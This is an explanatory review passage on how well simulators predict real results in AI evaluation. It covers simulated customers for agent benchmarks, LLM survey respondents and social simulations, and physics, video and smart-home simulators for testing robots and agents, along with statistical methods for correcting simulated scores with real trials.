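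Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for about half of the simulated failures but only a quarter of the failures with people. In most of the remaining failures with people, the participant had made the mistake, for instance by misunderstanding the task or completing only part of it. A developer who studied only simulated failures would put too much effort into the agent's execution and too little into helping it deal with confused customers.

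Simulated customers used polite words in 39 per cent of their messages, compared with 20 per cent for people, so Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to be less polite. The average gap shrank for speakers of African American Vernacular English, Indians and Kenyans but grew for speakers of Standard American English and Nigerians. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and home city from each country reduced the gap by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 for Kenya. Under the politeness prompt, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level, which the team takes as a sign that the estimates depend on the prompt. That evidence is weak, because a task with an even chance of success would change level about three times in four if the team repeated the five runs with the same prompt.

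### An index of likeness

Roboticists call the difference between simulated and real-world results the *sim-to-real gap*. Zhou and colleagues (2026) borrowed the term for a larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. 451 people in the United States played the customer across all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and 31 language models played the same parts. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, passed 63.6 per cent of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8 per cent with the most favourable one.

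People were much terser than the models. They used three words or fewer in 29 per cent of their messages, compared with 1 per cent for GPT-4o. One participant who wanted to return an air purifier answered the agent's request for details with just a name and a postcode, and took eight messages to finish. GPT-4o explained in full sentences what it knew and didn't know, and finished in three messages. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode" for the agent.

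Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. The first four cover communication style, the amount and timing of information, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. Each is itself an average over several habits that a program can count, such as the share of messages with a polite word. With *M* for the model's figure and *H* for people's, a habit scores

100 · 2 · min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

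Two equal figures score 100, and the score falls to 67 if one is twice the other. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of its messages and people were polite in 15.3 per cent of theirs, which gives a score of 48. The fifth score is 100 minus the average gap in success rates, and the sixth measures how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

Groups of people score about 93 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were better simulators only within OpenAI's GPT family. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, scored over 73, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 60. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation scored between 47 and 67. The paper contains two sets of scores that differ by up to 4 points for some models, so small gaps between models mean little.

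The models were also unreliable judges. Compared with the participants, GPT-5.1 rated the agent far higher for human-likeness and higher for willingness to use it again, but slightly lower for completing the task. The benchmark's grading program also disagreed with the participants, who considered the task done in 71 per cent of the conversations it failed, and only partly done or not done in a third of those it passed. Neither is clearly right, because the program accepts only one result even where another would have satisfied the customer, while a customer can't see the database and may believe in a refund that never happened.

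Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that faults in the tasks, the simulated users and the grading compound. If the three stages preserve 70, 80 and 75 per cent of what a test should measure, only 42 per cent remains. Caban offers this as a heuristic. Errors at different stages can also cancel, as they seem to have done in the blast contest.

The participants in both studies were themselves stand-ins for real customers. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to remove conversations in which participants played their part badly, which probably removed some of the most confusing customers and made the agent look better. But real customers know what they bought and have no instruction sheet to misread. The success rate with real customers could be higher or lower than 63.6 per cent.

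### Likeness or the right reactions

Developers need the simulated success rate to be accurate, and a simulated customer that behaves more like a person doesn't necessarily make it so. In Zhou and colleagues' published figures, the average of the four behaviour scores is almost unrelated to the gap in success rates. The correlation across the 31 models is between 0 and −0.2, depending on which of the two sets of figures one uses. It would be strongly negative if more humanlike customers gave more accurate success rates. The true correlation may be somewhat stronger, because many models have similar gaps and each gap comes from a limited number of conversations.

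A small experiment in the same study supports this. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the 11 per cent for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, well above the 6 per cent for people, and the average gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

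*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested how a simulated user reacts when the assistant gets worse, which is closer to testing a mechanism. In 4,146 conversations, 897 people shopped for clothes with one of two assistants, one helpful and the other designed to misinterpret keywords, dwell on trivia and search badly. People's average reported frustration was 0.06 with the helpful assistant and 0.16 with the bad one, and their satisfaction was 0.38 with the helpful assistant compared with 0.23.

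The team built three simulated shoppers from Google's Gemini models. The first had only written instructions, including one to quit if it felt too annoyed. The second also saw three similar real conversations before each message, and the third had further training on real conversations. In the main test, the second and third could learn only from conversations with the good assistant, and then talked to the bad one. They showed more frustration in their messages, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people had. In a shorter account also called *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) write that the first shopper mostly stayed polite and patient.

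None of the three passed for human. A language model trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones was right 99 per cent of the time, and a simple program that looked only at words and pairs of words was right 92 per cent. A simulated shopper can therefore react to a new situation in roughly the right way even if it is obviously artificial.

The evidence for those reactions has weaknesses. Another language model judged how frustrated the shoppers were, and its judgements of real people had a correlation of only 0.17 with their own reports. Human observers did no better. The study also tested only one kind of bad assistant and did not check whether the better simulators would help a developer build an assistant that people prefer. Meshi and Goldman say it is an open question how much realism developers need.

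On balance, these studies suggest that reacting the right way matters more than human-like detail, but none of them isolates the mechanism responsible. In τ-bench, the flow of information is a likely candidate, because an agent can't change an order it can't find, while whether the customer says "please" should make little difference. Researchers could test this by changing one of the simulated customer's habits at a time, for example by having it give its order number only when asked, and checking whether the agent's success rate moves closer to its rate with real people.

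### When the simulator invents the facts

Language models can also simulate the systems that an agent works with, such as a hospital's patient records. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for 382 professional tasks, from emergency triage to customs declarations. When the agent calls a tool, a language model generates a plausible response from a description of the situation.

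To find out how much the simulator matters, they tested eight agents with three different ones:

| Model simulating the tools | Average success of the eight agents |
|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 67.9% |
| **Qwen 3.5 Plus** | 63.4% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 was the best of the eight agents but the worst simulator. In one task it simulated, the agent had to discharge a patient and move another into the vacated room. GPT-5.2 invented two more empty rooms, and the agent used one of them and failed the task. In another task, GPT-5.2 left the only suitable specialist off a staff list. In a third, it refused a return because the deadline had passed, although the task had no deadline check. Its responses looked as convincing as the others, but they got the few facts that decided the outcome wrong.

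The comparison favours Gemini 3 Flash, because Hu and colleagues had used it to create the tasks and to filter out those that no agent could solve. They still conclude that a capable simulator gives reliable rankings, because Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus put 24 of the 28 pairs of agents in the same order. That test is lenient, since even GPT-5.2 agreed with Gemini 3 Flash on 21 of the 28 pairs, with one tie, according to the published scores. Agreement between simulators also can't show that either matches a real hospital.

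### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers who use language models as survey respondents typically give the model a person's details, such as age, sex and education, and ask it to answer as that person would. They repeat this with many descriptions to get a simulated sample. They can also run an experiment by showing a message to some of the simulated people and comparing their answers with those of the rest.

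The position paper *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* describes two groups of findings that seem to conflict. In the first, the effects that GPT-4 predicted for hundreds of experimental comparisons correlated strongly with the effects on real people. Some of those experiments came after the model's training data ended, so it can't have memorized their results. In the second, regressions estimating how simulated respondents' answers depend on characteristics such as age gave different results from regressions on real data. The simulated answers also changed with the wording of the prompt and over time.

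An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a population is half young and half old, 40 per cent of the young and 60 per cent of the old support a policy, and a message raises support by 5 points in each group. A simulation that swaps the two groups' support levels but gets the 5-point rise right will correctly predict both overall support and the effect of the message, but anyone who uses it to decide which group to persuade will choose the wrong one. An experimental effect is a difference between two sets of answers, so any error common to both cancels out. As with Proxy A, a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the predicted effects are the right size.

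The paper's main argument is that predicting an outcome differs from identifying its cause. Imagine a simulated town whose residents discuss a new road and end up in two hostile camps. There are three possible explanations:

- The model's training data contain many accounts of towns that split over such questions, and it reproduces the usual ending.
- The prompts describe some residents as stubborn, and the model plays them as described.
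- The split really does arise from the residents' conversations with one another.

The final opinions may be identical in all three cases, so researchers can't tell the cases apart by matching the results to a real town. This is another case of equifinality. According to the paper, simulations can be a source of forecasts and hypotheses, but researchers should treat them as evidence about people only after stating and testing the assumptions that link the result to a cause.

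This demand is too strict for someone who only wants a forecast, since a record of accurate predictions on new experiments is good evidence that the next one will be accurate too, as long as conditions stay similar. It makes more sense for someone who wants to know what would happen if the town banned public meetings. Some of the checks are easy. For example, a researcher can rerun the simulated town without any conversations, and if the residents still split, the conversations didn't cause the split.

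### Too human to model

Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026), in *Too human to model*, object to something else. They think language models can be too detailed for a simulation meant to explain how a society works, even if every technical fault disappears. They make the case with a thought experiment based on Frank Bass's 1969 model of how new products spread. If *F* is the share of people who already have the product, the share who adopt it in the next year is

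*f* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

Here *p* is the influence of advertising and *q* is the influence of other people. With *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.15, 1 per cent of people adopt the product a year at the start, 4.25 per cent when half already have it, and 1.45 per cent when 90 per cent have it. The total number of adopters therefore follows an S-shaped curve, and anyone can see how changing *p* or *q* affects it.

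Zeng and colleagues imagine replacing the equation with 100 language-model consumers, among them an enthusiast called Novy and a traditionalist called Stony, and run into five difficulties:

1. A step in the Bass model lasts a year, but a conversation lasts minutes. Either one chat has to represent a year of changing opinions, or the computer has to generate an unmanageable amount of small talk.
2. Left alone, the consumers may chat about the weather or never reach a decision. If the modeller tells them to discuss the product and decide within ten rounds, the conversations lose the spontaneity that was the reason for using language models.
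3. A rule such as "adopt after seeing six advertisements" would make decisions clear, but the conversations would then be unnecessary.
4. Stony has to remain a traditionalist and also change his mind believably over the years.
5. At the end there are thousands of pages of dialogue and a curve, with no parameter like *q* to explain the curve's shape.

They conclude that the result falls into an "uncanny valley", where it is more realistic than simple rules but recognisably not human, and too complex to explain anything. They think language models are more useful where the conversation itself is the subject, as in mock trials, negotiations and training for doctors.

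This argument has no data behind it, and parts of it go too far. A modeller can still experiment on Novy and Stony by removing the advertisements or cutting them off from their friends, and compare the resulting curves. The Bass model isn't a full explanation either, because *q* lumps together advice, imitation and social pressure. But the first difficulty is serious for accuracy as well as for understanding. Nobody has measured how much opinion change one simulated chat should stand for, and realistic dialogue doesn't supply that number. The modeller has to guess it or tune it, and the speed of adoption depends directly on the value chosen.

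### Putting a bound on the gap

Even without knowing why a simulation works, researchers can estimate how wrong it is likely to be on a new question. Iyengar, Lin and Wang (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, give a method that needs only a set of questions that both real and simulated people have answered. The real average for each question is itself uncertain, because it comes from a sample, and the method allows for this:

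1. For each question, calculate a range that probably contains the true average. If answers run from −1 to 1 and *n* people replied, the true average lies within *r* of the sample's average with a confidence of at least *γ*, where

   *r* = 2 · √[ln(2 / (1 − *γ*)) / (2*n*)]

With 500 people and *γ* = 0.87, *r* is about 0.105. The method then takes the point within *r* of the people's average that is furthest from the simulated average. If people averaged 0.2 and the simulation 0.5, the gap counts as 0.405 instead of 0.3. The method sorts these worst-case gaps from smallest to largest and uses the value at position *γτ* + (1 − *γ*) to bound the gap for a share *τ* of new questions.

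For 90 per cent of new questions, the position is 0.87 × 0.9 + 0.13 = 0.913, which is roughly the 215th gap in the list when there are 235 questions. The position is a little above 0.9 because up to 13 per cent of the ranges may miss the true average, so some of the listed gaps may be too small. Like Wilks's formula, the method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

Iyengar and colleagues applied it to four language models, using 235 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 64 countries. All four did better than random answers on more than 80 per cent of the questions, and GPT-4o was the most accurate. But each model made a few very large errors, which an average would have hidden. On another set of questions, several models did worse than random answers.

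The published curves use a version of the rule that is exact only for a very large number of questions. With 235 questions and 95 per cent confidence, the strict version lowers the guaranteed 90 per cent by about 10 points and also requires a more cautious position in the list. Asking more people can narrow the ranges, but only adding questions will reduce the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of questions.

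The bound also assumes that new questions resemble the old ones, as if both were drawn at random from the same collection, so it may fail for a new topic or after public opinion shifts. Because it concerns the average answer of the whole population, it would not have detected the problem in the simulation that swapped the young and the old. Researchers who care about such differences can apply the method to each group separately if they have enough real answers from every group.

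## Simulators for testing robots and other physical agents

A simulated robot has to do more than produce an answer, as a simulated survey respondent does. It may have to pick up a cup without dropping it, so its simulator has to account for weight, friction and timing as well as information. Unlike survey researchers, robot developers can set up the same scene on a real table and see whether the robot does what the simulation predicted.

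### How a simulator scores a robot

A robot's policy, the program that controls it, typically takes camera images and an instruction such as "stack the bowls" and returns commands for the arm. A test in a physics simulator runs as a loop:

1. The simulator draws what the robot's cameras would see.
2. The policy receives the images and returns its next movements.
3. The simulator calculates, in steps of a few thousandths of a second, how the arm moves and what it touches, grips or pushes.
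4. When time runs out or the task ends, a program checks where the objects are and gives a score.

Researchers then run the same policy on a real robot, with the objects in roughly the same places. Doing this for several policies and tasks gives pairs of simulated and real success rates, which they can compare by correlation or rank violation.

SIMPLER, which Li and colleagues released in 2024, was an influential early simulator for testing robots. They took policies trained on real robots and tested them in simulation, the reverse of the usual practice of training in simulation and testing in reality. They aimed for just enough realism to rank the policies correctly. For six policies on three kinds of task, the average correlation between simulated and real success was 0.92, and the average rank violation was 5.6 points. For an easier check, which measures how closely a policy's commands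 match recorded demonstrations, the averages were 0.31 and 37.5 points.

### Control and appearance

Li and colleagues also changed parts of the simulator to find out which ones mattered. They replayed recorded commands and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the simulated arm followed the real arm's path. Settings that doubled the tracking error raised the rank violation on one task from 3.1 to 7.0 points, and settings that tripled the error raised it to 10.0.

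Making the simulation look more like the real scene also helped, but only when the background, drawer and robot all matched. The team pasted a photograph of the real background behind the scene and copied real colours and textures onto the drawer and the robot. Together, the three changes cut the average gap between simulated and real success from 27 to 14 points and lowered the rank violation from 8.7 to 5.0. With a realistic background and drawer but an unrealistic robot, the rank violation rose to 14.2. The team suspects that inconsistent scenes confuse the policies. The test included only three policies, so a single pair in the wrong order could account for much of the change.

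A further experiment gives better evidence that the simulator captured something real, because it revealed a weakness in simulation before anyone had looked for it on the real robot. One policy never succeeded when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded 29 per cent of the time with one corrected version. Another policy was much less sensitive to the change. When the team then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, the first policy was again the more sensitive one.

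### Contact and the shape of a bowl

Mass and friction seemed less important in SIMPLER. Varying the weight of a drink can and the friction of the gripper and a drawer changed success rates by at most 15 per cent, and the simulator still ranked the policies well. But gripping a can and pulling a drawer are fairly forgiving tasks. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (Verma, Cilio and colleagues, 2026) cites a rope experiment in which the rank violation rose from 17.4 to 24.8 points when researchers replaced separately fitted stiffnesses with a single value.

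Verma and colleagues built two simulated copies of the same two-armed robot station. For the careful copy, they measured the size of each object, estimated its mass and friction, and gave most of the hollow objects an accurate inner surface. The default copy followed a common open-source recipe, with sizes judged by eye and standard physical settings. Two policies attempted five tasks, 20 times each in both copies and in reality. These are some of the average scores, as percentages of the maximum:

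| Task and policy | Real robot | Careful copy | Default copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stack bowls, MolmoAct2** | 60% | 52% | 34% |
| **Move a metal cup, π0.5** | 37% | 38% | 3% |
| **Put bottles in a bin, π0.5** | 50% | 47% | 45% |
| **Stack blocks, MolmoAct2** | 12% | 26% | 43% |

Across all ten combinations, the average error was 7.0 points for the careful copy and 17.5 for the default one. Their scores had correlations of 0.90 and 0.51 with the real scores, but with only ten combinations, the difference between these correlations could be due to chance.

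To calculate collisions, the default copy replaced each object with a set of simple solid shapes, which filled in the hollows of the bowls and the mug. This error is much like leaving the bending out of the ruler. A more detailed picture of a bowl doesn't help a robot stack it if the simulator treats the bowl as solid. But we can't tell from the study how much this mattered, because the two copies also differed in size, mass, friction and background.

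The researchers work for Kaedim, the company whose software produced the careful copy, but an independent company ran and graded the real trials. Where the researchers had several batches of simulated runs, their reported results use only the latest. Averaging all the batches they published gives errors of about 8 and 16 points, so the choice of batch doesn't explain the result.

Both simulated copies greatly overestimated how well MolmoAct2 stacks blocks. The real robot scored zero in 13 of 20 attempts, but no attempt in either copy did. Changing the friction of the fingers, the camera exposure and the controller settings didn't remove the error. Verma and colleagues suspect that the simulated arm, which was the same in both copies, responds to commands differently from the real one.

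Errors in simulated contact can also make a good policy look bad. According to *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), a policy often puts an object in the right place, the simulator's contact calculation then throws it out, and the benchmark counts a failure. A check of the final positions can't distinguish this from a failure by the policy itself. The paper's tool, SimuGuard, monitors every physics step and reruns the episode with one setting of the contact calculation changed.

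Nobody yet knows how much these details affect the choice between policies. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which describes a simulator for industrial tasks, lists the effects of contact models, motor behaviour and time steps on policy rankings as unmeasured. The simulator's detailed models of contact and touch have not been compared with a physical robot either.

### Three simulators on the same tasks

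*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compares three simulators using five policies and up to nine tasks. The researchers changed the appearance of the scene, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object to be handled, and looked at which change did most harm:

| | Average Pearson correlation | Average rank violation | Most harmful change |
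|---|---|---|---|
| **REALM** | 0.79 | 3.0 points | New object |
| **VLA-Arena** | 0.73 | 6.0 points | New layout |
| **SIMPLER** | 0.40 | 12.8 points | New layout (new objects not tested) |
| **Real robot** | | | New object |

SIMPLER's correlation was less than half of what its creators had reported. The earlier result wasn't necessarily wrong, but it did not carry over to different policies, different tasks and a different real robot. VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly when the instructions changed but no better than chance when the appearance changed, a difference hidden by averaging over all conditions.

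The study recommends simulators in which policies fail for the same reasons as in reality. This is sensible advice, but the evidence for it is thin because it comes from only three simulators. The real results are also noisy. Each policy had five real attempts per task and type of change, so even over nine tasks, a success rate near 50 per cent has a random error of about 7 points. And because the simulators differ in physics, graphics and much else, the comparison can't show which feature made REALM better.

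Giving the policies a little extra training in REALM, to get them used to its graphics, raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.88. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the policies adapted so much to the simulator that their weaknesses no longer resembled those they showed in the real world. Finding the best number required the real results, so this is a form of calibration, and the improvement may be smaller for new policies.

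### When less realism helps

In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained three kinds of legged robot to navigate using cameras, in two simulators and at different levels of physical detail. The robots trained with less detail did better in the real world, which seems to contradict the conclusions above. Robots in the detailed simulation got less practice because it ran slowly, and they learned to rely on details of the physics that were wrong. A simple model of how the robot moves, built from real measurements, worked better.

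Both explanations concern training, so the result gives little reason to test robots in crude simulators. Speed matters less in testing, because a policy may need an enormous number of attempts to learn but a test needs far fewer. A policy trained on real robots also hasn't had the chance to learn a simulator's mistakes. The result does agree with the later work on control, since Truong and colleagues got their improvement from measured motion and Li and colleagues got theirs from matching the measured path of an arm.

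The tasks differ as well. A simple model of movement can be enough for a robot crossing a room, which mostly needs to avoid touching things, but useless for one stacking bowls, which has to touch them in the right way. No study has yet trained and tested the same policies at several levels of simulation detail on both kinds of task. Such a study would show how much of the disagreement comes from the task.

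### Video models as simulators

A physics simulator needs a three-dimensional model of every object, and these models take time to build. A learned video model, often called a world model, instead predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's planned movements. The policy then chooses the next movements based on the predicted images, and the process repeats.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's robotics team tested robot policies in simulation using Veo 2, a general video generator that they trained further on robot recordings. The model generated matching views for four cameras. Each test lasted eight seconds, and people watched the video to decide whether the robot had succeeded. The team compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials.

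In familiar scenes, the video model ranked eight versions of a policy accurately but understated their success rates. The team then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, and recreated the edited scenes in the laboratory. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce success the most and the toys the least. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but it was based on four types of change for a single policy, and four unrelated pairs of numbers would give a correlation that high about one time in 14. The ranking of the eight versions is better evidence that the model can help choose between policies.

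The team also placed hazards in the edited scenes to look for dangerous behaviour, and reproduced some of that behaviour on real robots. This is a good use for a video model, because testing an unsafe robot around real people could injure them.

Veo underestimated real success rates, but other video models can overestimate them. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations between simulated and real scores on four tasks, with the simulated scores slightly higher. A user who wants an absolute success rate therefore has to measure the particular model's bias.

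The results also depend on who judges the video. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that a video model's ranking of eight policies closely matched a leaderboard based on real robots, with GPT-4o judging the results, and that more trials improved the match. But language models that interpret images are still unreliable judges of robots. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 13 of them in which the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing would score 0.5. If a judge were right 77 per cent of the time on both, it would report a true success rate of 90 per cent as 72, and a true rate of 10 per cent as 28. The ranking would stay the same, but the gap would shrink from 80 points to about 43.

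*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 14 video models on 16 measures of video quality and on three practical uses: producing training data, testing policies and planning actions. Models that produced good video did not reliably perform well in these uses, even though some of the quality measures covered physical plausibility. For policy testing, the paper compared the video models with a physics simulator instead of real robots, so a model could lose points for not reproducing the simulator's mistakes. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) adds real robots and data from touch sensors.

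### The lights that went off too late

AI agents can control household devices as well as robot arms. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied these devices in *SimVerity*. In their main comparison, they ran the same fixed series of commands in a simulator called SimuHome and in a real home, where they used a camera to observe the lights. The commands switched lights on or off, and the researchers checked each result after a chosen delay, sometimes only a twentieth of a second.

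SimuHome passed all 240 trials. In the real home, the answer depended on what "success" meant:

| Question | Failures in 240 real trials |
|---|---|
| **Did the software show the new state as soon as the command finished?** | 240 |
| **Did the software show the new state at the time of the check?** | 20 |
| **Did the camera see the new state at the time of the check?** | 42 |
| **Did the light end up in the right state?** | 0 |

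All 42 failures caught on camera happened when a light was switching off and the check came within a quarter of a second. The simulator treated success as a fixed state and left out the time a lamp takes to go dark and the way the home's software reports the change. Some software reports the new state only after a device confirms that it has acted, while other software reports it up to half a second early. At two other sites, where the relays that switched the lamps waited for confirmation, the researchers found no false reports, though the cameras there were too slow to check the shortest delays.

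SimuHome gave the correct final state for every light, and a light that stays on for an extra quarter of a second is harmless. Zhan and colleagues chose lights because the same kind of error could be dangerous with a heater. Some errors also last much longer. When someone switched on a television by other means, the software kept reporting the old state, in two cases for at least about 160 seconds.

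Adding a second simulator didn't help because it had the same omission as SimuHome. The two gave the same result on every trial that both could evaluate. The second simulator couldn't evaluate the shortest delay because its clock moved in steps of a tenth of a second.

The researchers could still predict many of the failures. They sorted earlier trials by what was being checked, whether the device was switching on or off, and which chain of devices was involved. They estimated each group's risk from the share of its simulated passes that had failed in reality, using the Jeffreys smoothing that Williams and colleagues used for chatbots.

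They fixed these risks in advance and applied them to a chain in which a door sensor controls a lamp. They had never measured this chain physically, so the method used the risks of broader groups instead. The passes they checked came from the home's real software running with virtual devices, not from SimuHome.

They judged the forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise). Lower is better, and always predicting 50 per cent scores 0.25:

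| Forecast | First 3 sessions | Next 8 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust every pass (1% risk)** | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| **Use only the chain of devices and the delay** | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| **Look up each device's measured delays** | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| **Full risk profile** | 0.111 | 0.088 |

The full profile beat the forecast based on the chain and delay in all 11 sessions. But in the last eight, when curtains kept the room's lighting steady, looking up each device's delays beat the full profile seven times, as one would expect if delay is the mechanism behind the failures. The evidence is also narrow, because all the sessions took place in one home and six of the last eight had identical outcomes.

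### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Even a biased simulator can save real trials if researchers measure its errors on a sample. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, call their method SureSim. They run *n* trials both in reality and in simulation, and *N* more in simulation alone. If *Y* is a real score and *f* a simulated one, the estimate of the policy's real average is

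*μ* = (1/*N*) Σ *f*ⱼ + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)

The first part is the average of the extra simulated trials. The second part corrects it by the average error in the paired trials. In one experiment, a policy trained to pick up a tomato had to pick up other objects. It scored 0.174 on average in the extra simulations. In the paired trials it scored 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in simulation, so the correction is 0.058 and the estimate is 0.232. (The version of SureSim that worked best also counts the paired simulations in the first average, which makes little difference when *N* is large.)

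With unlimited simulation, the remaining uncertainty comes only from the paired differences. The method therefore helps if *Y* − *f* varies less from trial to trial than *Y* does. Multiplying every *f* by a suitable weight can reduce the variation further. If *ρ* is the correlation between real and simulated scores, the best weight leaves a fraction 1 − *ρ*² of the variance of *Y*. The *n* real trials are then as informative as

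*n* / (1 − *ρ*²)

real trials without simulation. For 50 real trials, a correlation of 0.9 gives 50 / 0.19, or about 263. A correlation of 0.3 gives 50 / 0.91, or about 55, so unlimited simulation would be worth only five extra trials.

The measured savings were smaller than this formula suggests:

| Experiment, with 60 real trials | Correlation | Ideal value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tomato policy** | 0.70 | 118 trials | about 80 (over 25% saved) |
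| **General policy, four positions** | 0.59 | 92 trials | about 75 (over 20% saved) |
| **General policy, three easy positions** | −0.05 | 60 trials | no saving |

SureSim uses a weight of 1 instead of the best weight, but this makes little difference in the first two experiments. For the tomato policy, the variance was 0.104 for the real scores and 0.054 for the differences, which would still make 60 trials as informative as about 116. Most of the shortfall probably comes from how SureSim calculates its margin of error. The margin has to be valid for any distribution of scores and for a small number of trials. It also has to allow for differences between two scores, which can range from −1 to 1, while a single score ranges only from 0 to 1.

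That caution helps keep the error margins reliable. In *Leveraging Correlation Across Test Platforms for Variance-Reduced Metric Estimation*, Luo, Yang and colleagues use the correlation more directly and report large savings for self-driving cars and four-legged robots. But when Badithela and colleagues tried that approach on cases where they knew the answer, in some cases its error margins missed the true average more often than they should have.

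The correlation in the formula also differs from the ones that simulator developers usually report, because it compares individual trials of one policy rather than the average scores of several policies. In the three easy positions, the general policy scored 0.98 in reality and 0.93 in simulation, so the simulator was nearly right about the average but couldn't predict which few attempts would go badly. A developer therefore can't tell from a high correlation between policies how many real trials a simulator will save.

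The paired trials also have to be a random sample of the situations the estimate is meant to cover. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used more than 2,000 others from a digital collection. In the second experiment, the general policy scored 0.82 in simulation on copies of the real objects but 0.77 on the digital ones, so the correction lowers its estimated real score from about 0.83 to 0.78. The lower estimate is right only if the digital objects, rather than the toys, represent what the robot will meet.
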